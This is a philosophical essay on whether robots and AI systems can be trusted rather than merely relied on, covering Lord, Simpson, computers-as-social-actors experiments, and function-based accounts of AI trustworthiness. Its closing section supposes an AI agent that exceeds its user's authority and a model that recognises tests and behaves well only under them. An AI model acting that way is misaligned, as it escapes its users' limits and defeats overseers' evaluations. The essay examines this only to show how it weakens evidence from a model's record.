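A robot's freedom from temptation may be a reason to rely on it but not to trust it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the power to betray as a condition of trustworthiness, and a machine that cannot want to abandon the farmer arguably lacks this power. One could object that the people we trust most are those too devoted to betray anyone, such as a mother who could not leave her child in danger. But she is steadfast because of what she cares about, while the robot in Lord's argument is steadfast because it cares about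 nothing, so it offers the kind of assurance that a good lock does.

### Respecting values without human motives

Lord's next argument is more promising. She thinks Simpson assumes that any agent that acts on values must do so as humans do. A robot might behave in ways that respect people's values by some other means, and civilians might be able to trust it on that basis.

She does not describe these other means, but an example can show what they would have to achieve. Suppose the army has two machines, and each has to protect the farmer's identity after he reports the bomb. One has a list of names that it never transmits. The other works out what the insurgents could infer from its movements, so after talking to the farmer it visits six other houses to keep anyone watching from telling who gave the information. No rule requires these extra visits, and the machine would stop making them if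 the farmer moved to another district and was out of danger.

The machine with the list guards against one leak that an engineer foresaw. The farmer can rely on it as he relies on a locked drawer. The machine that makes the extra calls adjusts its behavior to what would happen to him, and it can do so in situations that nobody listed. It seems to take him into account, although it may feel nothing for him. This argument therefore supports normative trust and not only reliance.

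The machine makes the extra calls because the farmer is in danger. That danger is its motive if a motive can be any consideration that moves a trustee to do what is expected, but the machine has no motives if only creatures with feelings or wants can have them. So the example counts against requiring *human* motives, but it does not show that trust needs no connection between the trustor's situation and what moves the trustee.

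Jones would probably ask for more than the example provides, since she requires the trustee to treat someone's dependence as a compelling reason. Suppose an engineer could change one setting and make the machine expose informants, and it would then pick out the farmer just as skilfully. That would not be enough to show that his danger had only been information the machine used and never a reason for it, because people can change too. A soldier who protects informants this year may betray them next year if his officers persuade him that informants are traitors. A soldier who cares about the farmer would be harder to change, but this is a difference in stability, and controls on who can alter the setting might give the farmer enough of that.

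### When perverse outcomes become rare

Simpson objects that robots follow rules even when the results are perverse. Lord replies that such results may become rare enough, and mild enough, for trust to be rational, especially if robots have narrow tasks. She points out that some systems already derive their own rules from data. She admits that more complex systems carry a greater risk of unforeseen errors, so making them safe will not be easy.

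A simple calculation shows how much evidence the farmer would need. Suppose the village meets one robot every day, and on each day there is a probability p that it makes a grave mistake. The probability that n days pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now suppose the farmer has seen 200 quiet days. A robot with a p of 1.5% would produce such a record about one time in twenty, because 0.985²⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The record is therefore reasonable evidence that p is no higher than 1.5%. But with a p of 1.5% the chance of at least one grave mistake in the following year is

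1 − 0.985³⁶⁵,

or more than 99%. To have equally good evidence that the chance of a grave mistake in a year is below 5%, the farmer would need about 21,300 quiet days, which is more than 58 years.

The army could collect this evidence much faster than the farmer could. A hundred robots running the same software in a hundred villages with similar conditions would produce 21,300 days of evidence in about seven months. Nobody could pool soldiers' records as confidently, because soldiers differ from one another. This helps Lord's case only if the farmer hears about mistakes in the other villages, and he would hear about them from the army, which wants him to accept the robots. Lord acknowledges that military technology is opaque, and that civilians may believe a robot is safe because they know of no disasters. She thinks trusting it may then be rational given their evidence, though it may in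 fact be unwise.

By itself, a low rate of mistakes supports only reliance, as it does with a lift. Lord adds that civilians may have other good reasons to trust the robots, such as the danger to their lives. But danger is a practical reason, like the need to catch the last bus, which *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* counts as a reason only to rely. Lord concludes only that it could be rational to trust a robot force, or at least not to *distrust* it. The difference matters in practice, because a farmer who neither trusts nor distrusts the robots might leave them alone but not tell them where the bomb is.

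A good record can still support normative trust if something else entitles the farmer to the robot's consideration, as a mechanic's role entitles his customer to his. Lord would say that a robot could also have a role in the farmer's life. Her case then depends on what a robot has to be like to be in such a relationship.

### Trusting what a robot appears to be

Lord then makes her boldest suggestion, that people may trust robots regardless of the robots' actual attributes. She appeals first to Cogley, who holds that a trustor must *believe* she is in a relationship with norms. The belief may be false. So a farmer who thought the robot on patrol owed him something could trust it, even if it owed nobody anything.

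Cogley allows this, but he considers such trust unreasonable, like the unfaithful man's trust in his partner. So his account supports the claim that people can trust a robot with no relevant attributes, but counts against the claim that such trust can be rational.

Lord also appeals to Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, who contrasts two ways of thinking about trust. Many philosophers begin with separate individuals who weigh their goals and the risks and then decide whether to trust. Coeckelbergh begins with social life, in which people already trust those around them, usually without having decided to, and only sometimes stop to assess them. This kind of trust arises from relationships and is not fully under anyone's control.

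If this is right, how a robot appears to the people around it matters more than what it is. A robot that seems to use language, act freely and take part in social relationships may become what Coeckelbergh calls a quasi-other. People may then give it "virtual trust" or "quasi-trust". They may also come to trust a robot that does not look human by living and working with it. He expects this to vary between cultures. For example, it may be harder for a robot to appear free enough in a society that highly values individual freedom.

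He defends the emphasis on appearance by comparing robots with people. We don't observe other people's motives or reasoning, only what they do, and we trust them anyway. So it might seem unfair to demand proof of a robot's motives before trusting it.

But people can have evidence of things they cannot observe. A doctor who cannot see an infection can infer it from a fever, because patients with infections have fevers more often than patients without them. Similarly, an expression of concern is evidence of concern, because people who care about us look worried when we are in trouble more often than people who don't, and it is hard to keep up a pretence for years. Suppose, however, that a manufacturer builds a robot to express concern whenever someone mentions a problem. It will do so whether or not anything about it makes it likely to help, so its expression is no evidence of whether it will.

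Coeckelbergh might answer that this still treats trust as a conclusion from evidence, when most trust comes before any inquiry. He is probably right about how trust often begins. But he also says that we sometimes trust in spite of good reasons not to, and that we may trust some robots too much. He recommends adjusting robots' appearance so that people expect the right things of them, which would be pointless if being trustworthy were only a matter of seeming so.

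### What the experiments on computers found

Lord supports her suggestion with evidence that people treat machines as social partners. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, review experiments in which people applied social rules and expectations, including gender stereotypes, to computers. In other experiments, people were polite to computers and ready to return favours. People did all this even when they denied that the computer had any human traits.

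Pupils tend to judge a lesson more kindly when their teacher asks their opinion of it than when a stranger does. In the best-known experiment, Clifford Nass and his colleagues tested whether people show computers the same politeness. A computer presented students with 20 facts about American culture, gave them a test, told them how they had done and praised its own teaching. The students then rated that computer, either on the same machine, on an identical one in another room or on paper. Those who used the same machine gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10, while those who used the other machine gave it 4.5.

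Each group had only ten students, and a later attempt to repeat the result failed. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) followed the original procedure with 132 participants and found an average rating of 5.7 in both conditions. ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors".) She suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new to them. She notes, though, that her participants may have assumed the two computers shared data through the internet and been polite to both for that reason. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* found that adults under 30 no longer showed the effect, but people aged 43 to 51 did. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the effect should still apply to chatbots, because they are newer than desktop computers and give richer social cues.

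Lord considers the possibility that people were responding to the programmer rather than the computer. Sundar and Nass (2000) tested this by giving all participants the same interaction with a computer but telling some that they were dealing with the programmers. The two groups responded differently, which suggests that people who think they are dealing with a computer don't simply have a programmer in mind.

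Even if the politeness effect were secure, politeness is not trust, since a customer can be polite to a salesman without believing him. Reciprocity is a little closer to trust. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer, as well as signs of retaliation. Retaliation resembles resentment, one of the reactive attitudes, but it doesn't require trust, since someone can kick a vending machine in retaliation without having trusted it.

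*My Roomba Is Rambo* (Sung, Guo and colleagues, 2007), a study of robot vacuum cleaners, is about attachment. It found that owners who developed a kind of intimacy with their Roombas took more pleasure in cleaning. Cosmos reports a survey in which about a third of households gave their robot a gender and 72% watched it for fun. Henrik Christensen, who co-wrote the 2007 study, also interviewed 30 owners in four countries, who placed the robot somewhere between a pet and an appliance. Their attachment could help them put up with a robot's technical failures, which is not how people usually react to betrayal. Someone who smiles when her Roomba gets stuck under the sofa again is fond of it, but she does not seem to hold it to any expectation.

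The case of ELIZA comes closest to trust. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote this early program to imitate a psychotherapist, and it did little more than rearrange what users typed into replies that kept the conversation going. Users still believed that it understood them, and Weizenbaum found his secretary confiding sensitive personal matters to it. This could be trust in the normative sense, if she expected it to hear and understand her. But people also confide in diaries without expecting the diary to hear or understand them. The story is more worrying if she did trust ELIZA, because it understood nothing she told it.

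### Emotional cues that mislead

In *If your device could smile* (2020), people played an investment game with a virtual agent whose behavior was either trustworthy or untrustworthy. They trusted it more when they could hear a smile in its voice, though a smile is poor evidence of how much money an artificial agent will return.

Masotti, in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, explains why people make this mistake. Suppose your car breaks down on a deserted road and two strangers offer to help, one smiling warmly and the other with a blank face and a flat voice. You would probably trust the one who smiled. This is sensible, because people who show compassion usually feel it, and compassion moves them to help. Similarly, a friend who looks guilty about having gossiped about you seems less likely to do it again than one who apologises in a monotone.

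A chatbot can show the same signs of emotion as a person without the feelings that make those signs informative. Masotti calls this the *Emotions-Trustworthiness Gap*. In his example, a man, Alan, tells a chatbot about his troubles. It replies that his suffering hurts it and that it will be there when he needs it, and he begins to depend on it. But the company that owns the chatbot could change it or shut it down the next day. Masotti adds that even if the chatbot does go on supporting Alan, its show of compassion gave him no evidence that it would.

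People sometimes keep responding this way even after learning how a machine works. Sherry Turkle and her colleagues introduced 30 children to a robot called Cog, and its developer showed them how it worked, including the long list of instructions that controlled it. Within minutes the children were again treating it as a playmate and competing for its attention. Masotti therefore doubts that regularly reminding people that a companion has no feelings would help much. Adults may respond better to reminders, but the experiments on politeness suggest that they too can behave socially towards machines while denying that anyone is there.

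These findings support Lord's claim about what people do, but they also limit it. In *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when it messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), 50 young men talked and made joint decisions with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Sometimes Pepper gave sound advice, and sometimes it interrupted the men or pressed illogical suggestions on them. It gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some of the men, and stayed still with others. Its mistakes reduced trust in both groups. So the men's trust depended on how the robot behaved, whereas Lord's boldest wording suggests that people might trust it regardless.

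The experiment also comes nearer than the others to measuring betrayal. When the lively robot made mistakes, activity rose in two brain regions, one that responds to broken expectations and another that helps people work out what someone intends. The two regions also began to work together more closely, which did not happen in men who dealt with the motionless robot. Ayaz and colleagues conclude that expressive behaviour leads people to treat a mistake as a social violation rather than a malfunction. This is reasonable, but brain activity is only indirect evidence that someone feels wronged, and being interrupted is a small wrong. Van 't Wout and colleagues found that unfair offers in the ultimatum game raised players' skin conductance, a bodily sign of emotion, when they came from a person but not when they came from a computer. Whether people can feel betrayed by a machine may depend a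 good deal on how it presents itself.

### From trusting to trusting rationally

Simpson could accept all of these findings, because he claimed that trusting robots would be foolish, and experiments in which people trust them foolishly do not contradict that. Lord recognises that the studies often fail to separate rational responses from emotional or irrational ones. She says that whether trust in appearances is rational depends on what counts as valid evidence, and she leaves that question open.

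She cannot leave it entirely open if she wants to show that such trust is rational. If feeling a bond with a robot were sufficient evidence of the bond, nobody who felt a bond could be trusting irrationally, not even a swindler's victim whose friends had all warned her about him. An account of rational trust has to allow that someone can be sincerely attached and still be wrong to trust.

The claim that a trustee needs no attributes is different from the claim that a trustor needs no *evidence* of them. Suppose the army props a dummy in uniform beside the path to the village at dusk. The farmer sees it from his window, takes it for a soldier on guard, and goes to bed trusting the soldier to raise the alarm if insurgents come. The dummy has no competence, values or understanding. The farmer's trust is still rational, because a figure in uniform at a guard post is nearly always a soldier, but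 it is misplaced, because nobody will raise the alarm.

In one sense, then, rational trust requires no attributes in the trustee. A trustor can have good evidence of attributes the trustee lacks, as Aisha had of Brett's kindness. But the farmer's trust in the dummy still depends on evidence. If he finds the next morning that the uniform is full of straw, he can no longer rationally trust the dummy to raise the alarm, even if the sight of it still helps him sleep. Trust in a robot that only seems to understand may likewise be rational until the trustor learns how the robot works. For trust to be well placed, however, the trustee must at least be able to do what the trustor expects.

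Simion and Willard-Kyle's default entitlement lets a pedestrian trust a driver without evidence about that driver, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that a trustee needs no attributes at all. The entitlement depends on a norm that drivers generally obey, and they can obey it only because they can see a red light and stop. The pedestrian doesn't need evidence that the driver has these abilities, but her trust is well placed only if the driver has them.

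Lord grants much of this. When trust rests on an *actual* relationship, she says, the trustee has to understand and respond to what the relationship requires. This takes some capacity for loyalty and for valuing some actions above others, but not a full capacity for moral reasoning. Understanding and loyalty are attributes, and a trustee that values keeping the farmer's secret above finishing its patrol early has something very like a motive, at least in the broad sense. Her bolder claims therefore hold, at most, for trust in appearances.

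Lord could best reply by giving up the claim that no attributes are needed while keeping the comparison with people. A trustor needs evidence that the trustee can do its part in the relationship, but this evidence can come entirely from its conduct. The farmer doesn't know how the machine that calls at six other houses works, or how his cousin's brain works. But he can see both respond to his danger in ways nobody could have listed beforehand. That would be hard to do without some grasp of his situation, whereas smiling or apologising would be easy. ELIZA's users would have learned that it lacked this grasp if they had asked it for advice, because it could only rephrase what they had said.

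This reply seems right about understanding, but conduct is weaker evidence of loyalty. The machine may protect the farmer only because its current instructions require it, in which case it would behave just as a loyal machine would until those instructions changed. The soldier under close scrutiny presented a similar problem. The farmer would want to know who can change the machine's instructions and what might lead them to do it.

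## Robots and AI systems as trustees

Simpson presents a dilemma for anyone who wants to send robots to war. If the robots cannot act from good character, civilians will have no good reason to trust them, for example by telling them where a bomb is, and the side that sends them will lose the kind of war he has in mind. If the robots can act from good character, they will matter morally as much as soldiers do, so a government gains nothing morally by sending them to be destroyed in soldiers' place.

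### Whether a trustworthy robot would be expendable

Lord accepts, for the sake of argument, that a robot able to act from good character would matter as much as a human soldier. But she thinks a robot could earn trust with some loyalty and without a full capacity for moral reasoning. She adds that moral status, meaning how much something matters for its own sake, may come in degrees. She takes the idea from Richard Arneson that status depends partly on how much a being can value, and how fully. A robot that values a few things within one relationship would then matter less than a person of good character, who values a great many. A government could send such robots, win the farmer's trust and still lose less than if it had sent soldiers.

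The size of the saving also depends on how many robots the army loses. Suppose a robot matters a fifth as much as a soldier, and the war would kill 100 soldiers. Losing 300 robots instead would be like losing 60 soldiers, which is still a saving, but losing 600 would be like losing 120. Commanders would probably risk robots more freely than people, which is much of the reason to have them, so the losses could cancel the saving even if each robot has a low status. Anyone who says that status comes in degrees needs some way to compare many small losses with fewer large ones, though some people will doubt that moral losses add up like this.

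It is also doubtful that moral status depends on the capacity to value. A newborn baby values far fewer things than a soldier does, but nobody would think it morally better for an army to lose babies instead of soldiers. Lord could answer that the baby will come to value a great deal, or that it matters because it is human, and that neither is true of a robot. These answers may be right, but they make status depend on something besides present capacities, so the robot's limited capacities alone would no longer show that its loss matters less.

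Lord says that a trustee needs some capacity for loyalty, but whether this would give a robot much moral status depends on what she means by loyalty. The machine that calls at six other houses to protect the farmer is loyal in the sense that it puts his safety above finishing its round. This seems too little to give it much moral status, because a lift that always answers the fire brigade's call first also has an order of priorities. A loyal dog is also glad when its owner comes home and distressed when he doesn't, so its life can go well or badly. If the robot's loyalty were like the dog's, destroying the robot would harm it as well as cost the army money.

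Such a loss could still be much less serious than a soldier's death. Armies use dogs to search for bombs, and most people think it better to risk a dog than a person, though the handler may grieve if the dog dies. So Lord seems right that something can be loyal without mattering as much as a human being.

But the dog matters mainly because it can suffer, and a robot might be loyal without being able to suffer. If so, the two halves of Simpson's dilemma need not go together. A robot with firm values and excellent judgement but no feelings might deserve the farmer's trust even though losing it would matter little. It would be wrong to waste a robot that felt terror, even if it understood nothing and so was no use to him. Simpson could reply that valuing something involves caring about it, and that nothing can care without feeling. This is plausible about people, but he would have to show that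 it holds for anything that could act well.

Simpson describes the turning point partly by how people would respond. He thinks that once robots could act from a motive, people could form relationships with them, care for them and hold them responsible. But people already become fond of vacuum cleaners, which have no motives. If losing a robot is bad because people would grieve for it, then it is already bad to lose a robot that charms the village by its manner, but not one that guards the village for years without anyone growing fond of it. The grief would be a real harm to the mourners, but it seems much smaller than the death of somebody's son.

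### The case for mere reliance

The question about motives also arises for the AI systems that people already use to diagnose illness or choose what to watch. Sceptics argue that trust, unlike reliance, requires a trustee that can have a certain kind of motive or bear responsibility for what it does. Since they think AI systems can do neither, they conclude that people can rely on AI but cannot properly trust it.

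*In AI We Trust* (Ryan 2020) accepts both premises. Ryan was responding to a European Commission expert group that wanted people to be able to trust AI technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. In his analysis, AI can meet three conditions of trust: the trustor is confident that the trustee will do something, believes it competent, and is vulnerable to what it does. But a trustor is also open to betrayal, and expects the trustee to act from good will or from a normative commitment to her. An AI system has no good will, he argues, because its decisions do not matter to it, and no normative commitment because it cannot answer for its actions.

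He borrows an example from Herman Tavani, who imagines a future car with a robot driver. Tavani tells it to run a red light because his wife urgently needs to get to hospital. The robot refuses, and resists when he tries to take control. Tavani feels let down, but he admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its software left it no choice. The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a human driver who refused to run a red light would not obviously betray his passenger either. A better test would be a robot that drove past the nearest hospital because another one had paid the manufacturer to bring it patients. The passenger would surely feel betrayed, though perhaps by the manufacturer rather than the robot.

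Ryan uses the name "rational account" for the view that trust is only a prediction and motives don't matter. He thinks this account describes reliance, and cites Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him without trusting him. But the mechanic who fears the inspector is in much the same position, and it seemed reasonable to trust him with the brakes. Anyone persuaded by that case can agree that AI has no good will and still doubt that it needs any to be trusted. Lack of responsibility is a better reason to conclude that AI can't be trusted, because the employer and the mechanic can both answer for what they do, and a machine apparently cannot.

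Ryan also fears that calling AI trustworthy would help companies shift blame onto it. Andreas Matthias had argued that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that a company should not escape responsibility just because its product doesn't behave as intended. This is a sensible reason to be careful how we talk about AI, but it does not show that trusting AI is impossible.

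His argument covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited task. A chatbot that advises people on their marriages, taxes and symptoms does not fit that description well. Breadth alone would not give it good will or make it responsible. But people rely on it in situations nobody specified beforehand, where a disposition to consider their interests would help them most.

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, reaches the same conclusion about medicine. He argues that an AI system has no motives, so it lacks both good will and the self-interested motives that Hardin describes. Hardin wrote that he would not trust a "fully programmed automaton", even one that could discover his interests and try to serve them, though he might come to rely on it heavily.

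Hardin asks little of a trustee's character, so it is surprising that a machine that served its user perfectly would fail his test when the price-fixing rivals pass it. He requires a motive because it explains why the trustee will keep taking the trustor's interests into account, and a well-made program might explain this better than a greengrocer's wish to keep customers. The program has no interest of its own that the user could threaten by going elsewhere, but its maker does, so Hardin could say that the user trusts the maker.

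Hatherley also argues that trusting a doctor creates an obligation that an AI system could not bear. If a system's wrong diagnosis led to a patient's death, we would blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. He worries that if systems diagnose more accurately than doctors, doctors will have to defer to them, and patients will depend on something that cannot be a proper object of trust. But a patient could still trust her doctor to choose the system carefully, notice when its answer makes no sense, and tell her the truth about it. Hatherley accepts that thermometers do little harm to trust, because the doctor interprets the reading. The loss of trust in medicine therefore depends on how much judgement doctors keep.

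He compares trusting AI to trusting the sun to rise. Ordinary speakers seem to treat the two differently. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The participants may all have been making the same mistake, but the comparison also misses a difference that doesn't depend on how people talk. A diagnostic system that misses tumours is not doing what it should, whereas the sun would not be malfunctioning if it failed to rise, because nobody made it for a purpose.

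### Obligations from functions

Kelp and Simion build their account of trustworthy AI on facts of this kind. They reject the sceptics' premise that trustworthiness requires good will, and do not claim that present systems have it. They think that to be trustworthy is to be disposed to fulfil one's obligations, so they need to explain how a machine can have obligations.

Kelp and Simion take the human heart as their model. Its function is to pump blood, so there are facts about how it should work. It should beat at a certain rate, and if it does so while properly connected to the arteries and veins, it should pump blood. AI systems have functions too. *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative* (Donati 2024) explains that, on Kelp and Simion's view, a function can come from the designer's intentions or from the reliable performance that keeps a device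 useful. They hold that the more strongly a system is disposed to perform its function in the way it is supposed to, the more trustworthy it is. Dong-yong Choi objects that a thing is not obliged to fulfil a function just because it has one. Kelp and Simion reply that the obligation holds only when the thing is working normally in normal conditions, so a navigation device that nobody ever installs in a car has not failed in its obligations.

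The qualities a system should have depend on its use. According to Donati, a credit-scoring system may have to explain its decisions so that people can understand why they were refused a mortgage. A diagnostic system may not have to if patients could not understand the explanation.

J. Adam Carter objects that this account faces a dilemma. A cancer-detection system has the function of accurately representing whether a patient has a tumour, but many other systems have functions of a different sort. AlphaCode writes useful computer code, and YouTube's recommender system keeps people watching. If only the function of accurate representation creates the relevant obligations, neither of these systems can count as trustworthy, and neither can most other AI, which seems wrong in AlphaCode's case. If every function creates such obligations, the recommender is perfectly trustworthy as long as it keeps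 people watching, even if it does so by promoting conspiracy theories.

Kelp and Simion accept that every function counts. In their view, the recommender can be trustworthy at keeping people watching, but not at preventing conspiracy theories, because that is not one of its functions. They compare it to a gangster who swiftly carries out any killing his boss orders. He is a trustworthy gang member, although what he does is much worse than spreading conspiracy theories. Rune Nyrup, who shares Carter's worry, suggests that an AI system's obligations come from the norms that should govern the social practice it is part of. Kelp and Simion agree that moral norms govern how people should use the recommender and whether they should change it or give it up, but they deny that these norms affect how trustworthy it is.

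This reply is consistent, but it gives a trustor less than she wants. Someone who opens YouTube trusts it, if she trusts it at all, to suggest something worth watching, not to keep her there all evening, but the company decides what the system is for. The gangster at least serves the man who trusts him. The farmer would have a similar problem with a patrol robot whose function was to find insurgents. The robot might do this very well by acting on his information in a way that exposed him. By the standard of functions, it would be trustworthy as a finder of insurgents, and he would need to ask whether protecting informants was also one of its functions.

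It is also unclear whether a function creates the kind of obligation that matters to trust. Hollis used his alarm clock to illustrate mere prediction, because a clock that fails to go off does nothing wrong. On Kelp and Simion's account, the clock has failed to do what it should. They think that trust, unlike reliance, involves a normative expectation, and that the norms of a system's functioning justify such an expectation. They therefore don't find it absurd that an AI system could betray someone. They add that anyone who does must explain away much ordinary speech, since people say that they trust their own car and distrust their neighbour's old wreck.

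But "should" seems to mean different things here. When a heart or a clock fails to do what it should, it needs treatment or repair, but we don't blame it as we would blame a borrower who failed to repay. If normative trust needs only the sense of "should" that applies to hearts and clocks, machines can easily qualify for it, but so can the shelf that was supposed to hold up the vase.

Kelp and Simion also give a practical reason for wanting a theory on which trust in AI systems can be rational. They say that these systems are now much better than doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, but that people who do not trust them may be unwilling to rely on them. Such a theory might help to change their minds. Patients do need a reason to rely on these systems, but good evidence of accuracy seems to provide one, whether or not we call the patient's attitude trust. A patient needs a test to be accurate,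 so she is mistaken if she refuses an accurate one because the machine has no good will towards her.

### Choosing a concept of trust

Perhaps these writers disagree because they use different concepts of trust. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI*, proposes asking which concept of trust it would be best to have. Whether trust requires motives is then partly for us to decide, and he examines what would follow if we decided that it doesn't.

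Several philosophers have proposed non-agential concepts of trust, which apply even to things that cannot have motives or commitments. C. Thi Nguyen says that to trust something is to rely on it without questioning whether it will come through, so a person can trust a rope or the ground under her feet. Nickel, who once explained trust as ascribing an obligation, has since proposed a concept of trust in medical AI that is closer to trust between people. A doctor who trusts a diagnostic system in this sense gives it discretion over something that matters and expects it to serve its purpose, but she blames its designer if it fails.

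Viehoff compares the two kinds of concept by what we need them to do, which includes separating trust from reliance and making sense of betrayal and distrust. On Nguyen's account, Kant's neighbours trusted him as soon as they stopped checking whether he was on time, so the account loses the contrast between trust and reliance that Baier used them to draw. But a concept that requires motives does not distinguish a driver who keeps checking whether her navigation app is right from one who follows it without thinking, though this difference matters a good deal to how vulnerable a driver is. Viehoff concludes that if everyone knew which concept they were using, neither would be clearly better.

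Ryan fears that people will say they trust machines and carry over assumptions that are true only of people. Viehoff is not convinced that this happens often, and cites evidence that people who judge AI in terms of trust are no more likely to hold it fully responsible. He also thinks the sceptics overlook a drawback of restricting the word "trust". If AI is not the kind of thing people can trust, they can't distrust it either, and can only decide not to rely on it. He thinks people need to be able to distrust obscure technology that large companies more or less force them to use. He offers no final verdict, but this inclines him towards a concept of trust that covers machines, perhaps one like Nickel's.

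People may not need to distrust the machine for this purpose. Someone can suspect the company behind a system of cutting corners, refuse to use the system and resent being pressed to. She will then be angry at people who can answer for what they have done. Attitudes may also affect behaviour less than Viehoff hopes. Everett and colleagues describe a study across several cultures in which people said they trusted moral advice from AI less than advice from humans, but revised their judgements about as much after either. Being able to call a system untrustworthy apparently does not stop people from following its advice.

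### Between persons and objects

Donati rejects both the claim that people can rely on AI but not trust it and the attempt to apply a full concept of trust to it. She thinks that sceptics treat an AI system as an inanimate object like a shelf, while Kelp and Simion define trustworthiness so broadly that they leave out the moral side of people's dealings with such systems. In her view, AI lies between human beings and inanimate objects, and trust comes in degrees along that range. A thermostat and a self-driving car both operate without supervision, but the car may have to "choose" between hitting one pedestrian and hitting another, and a passenger trusts it to do so in a way that reflects society's values.

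High stakes alone cannot make the difference, because a badly built bridge can kill more people than a car. Donati considers the similar case of a landmine and answers that an autonomous weapon, unlike a landmine, assesses a situation and decides whether to attack. This is the better part of her argument, because normative trust is reliance on something to take people into account, and the robot at the checkpoint has to give some weight to the lives of the wedding guests, even if it feels nothing for them.

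But Donati also says it may be a mistake to treat such systems as moral agents. She therefore seems to accept much of what the sceptics say about AI but deny that it means we can only rely on these systems. She does not say precisely what this intermediate kind of trust consists in, or whether a machine could betray someone who had it. Without answers, it is hard to distinguish it from reliance on a machine that makes very important decisions.

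Psychologists have found that people judge AI on moral grounds. Everett and colleagues distinguish *performance trust*, which concerns whether a system does its job reliably, from *moral trust*, which concerns whether it seems ethical and sincere. People can place moral trust in a system that is not a moral agent, as long as they treat it as one. Better sensors could make autonomous weapons more efficient than human soldiers, but people strongly disapprove of using these weapons in military strikes, largely because they regard them as less moral than soldiers. This somewhat supports Simpson's prediction that civilians would not trust robots, and counts against Lord's hope that competence might win them over. However, the finding concerns strikes, and a villager might feel differently about a robot that only guarded the road.

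People's moral judgements of AI can also be wrong. Everett and colleagues stress that a system may deserve trust without appearing to, or appear to deserve it when it doesn't. Engineers often hope that people will trust a system that explains its decisions, but the evidence that explanations increase trust is mixed. Kelp and Simion give the example of a practical joker who spreads false evidence against a perfectly trustworthy man. Nobody who saw the evidence ought to trust him, though he would be as trustworthy as before. A patient could likewise have misleading evidence against an accurate diagnostic system, and the system's accuracy alone would not make it rational for the patient to trust it.

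### Trusting the makers

The passenger whose robot driver took her past the nearest hospital would have good reason to feel betrayed by the robot's manufacturer. Viehoff thinks cases like this count against accounts such as Nickel's, on which we trust the machine but blame the designer. He argues that if I feel betrayed by the engineer who designed my phone, then I trusted the engineer's competence and good will, not the phone. Ryan likewise holds that eBay's users trust the company to protect them from fraud but only rely on the website and its algorithms to work. On this view, an AI system that harms someone has not broken her trust, but the people who developed or used it may have, by failing to take proper precautions.

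On this explanation, the familiar grounds for trust apply again. A company has commitments to its customers, an interest in keeping them and a reputation to lose, and a customer can consider these without asking whether a program has motives. Lord similarly expects civilians to hold only a robot's originators responsible as long as robots remain simple tools. The farmer would need to consider people including the government that sent the robot, the officers who instruct it and the engineers who built it.

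Viehoff suggests that trust in a system might influence its makers. Parents can make a teenager more responsible by leaving him in charge of his sister. Similarly, customers who say openly that they trust or distrust a product may lead its designers to accept higher standards for it. This could work on designers who care what customers think of them, but a company has much less reason to care when its customers have no alternative.

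Trust in the makers does not account for every disappointment. Suppose a careful company tests its medical system thoroughly, and the system still gives one patient terrible advice for unforeseeable reasons. She may be entitled to compensation, and Ryan is right that the company should not simply dismiss what happened. But the company can owe her money without having betrayed her, and it took her into account as well as anyone could. If she still feels betrayed, her feeling must be directed at the system itself. A sceptic would say that the feeling is misplaced, as it would be towards the shelf. Someone who thinks that the system really did take her symptoms and fears into account, and then stopped doing so, may find it harder to call the feeling misplaced.

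The makers' good will also guarantees little about what they have made. Fei Song proposes that people can trust a whole network of humans and machines if the humans are trustworthy and the machines reliable. Kelp and Simion object that such a network could still do systematic injustice to some group. A bank's officials may all be fair and its programs may all work as intended, but their combined rules may still lead the bank to repeatedly refuse loans to people from one district. A trustor therefore needs evidence both that the makers mean well and that they can control the results of what they do.

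### Whether a good record can replace character

That control can fail even before a system reaches the public. A company might find in internal tests that its new AI agent sometimes does more than its user has authorised, and decide not to release it. That decision would be evidence about the company as well as the agent. The case also bears on Lord's suggestion that people can trust on the basis of conduct alone. A good record may be enough for one task in familiar conditions, as it is with the mechanic and his brakes. But someone who lets an AI agent act for her on many different tasks cannot list everything she would not want it to do. She needs assurance that it will recognise where its authority ends in situations its record does not cover, and good character was attractive in a soldier because it offered that kind of assurance.

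A good record is even weaker evidence if the system can tell when someone is testing it. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without once exceeding its authority. By the standard used for the robot's quiet days, this is good evidence that it exceeds its authority in fewer than about 0.3% of tasks, provided it cannot distinguish tests from ordinary work. If it recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only about 100 tests show how it behaves otherwise, and they are good evidence only of a rate below about 3%. Like the soldier's lapse in front of his officers, a failed test is still far more informative than a pass. All of this evidence is also about one version of a model. A person who changes jobs usually keeps the same character, but a company can replace a model overnight and keep the name, so the user has to find out how far the old record applies to the new model.
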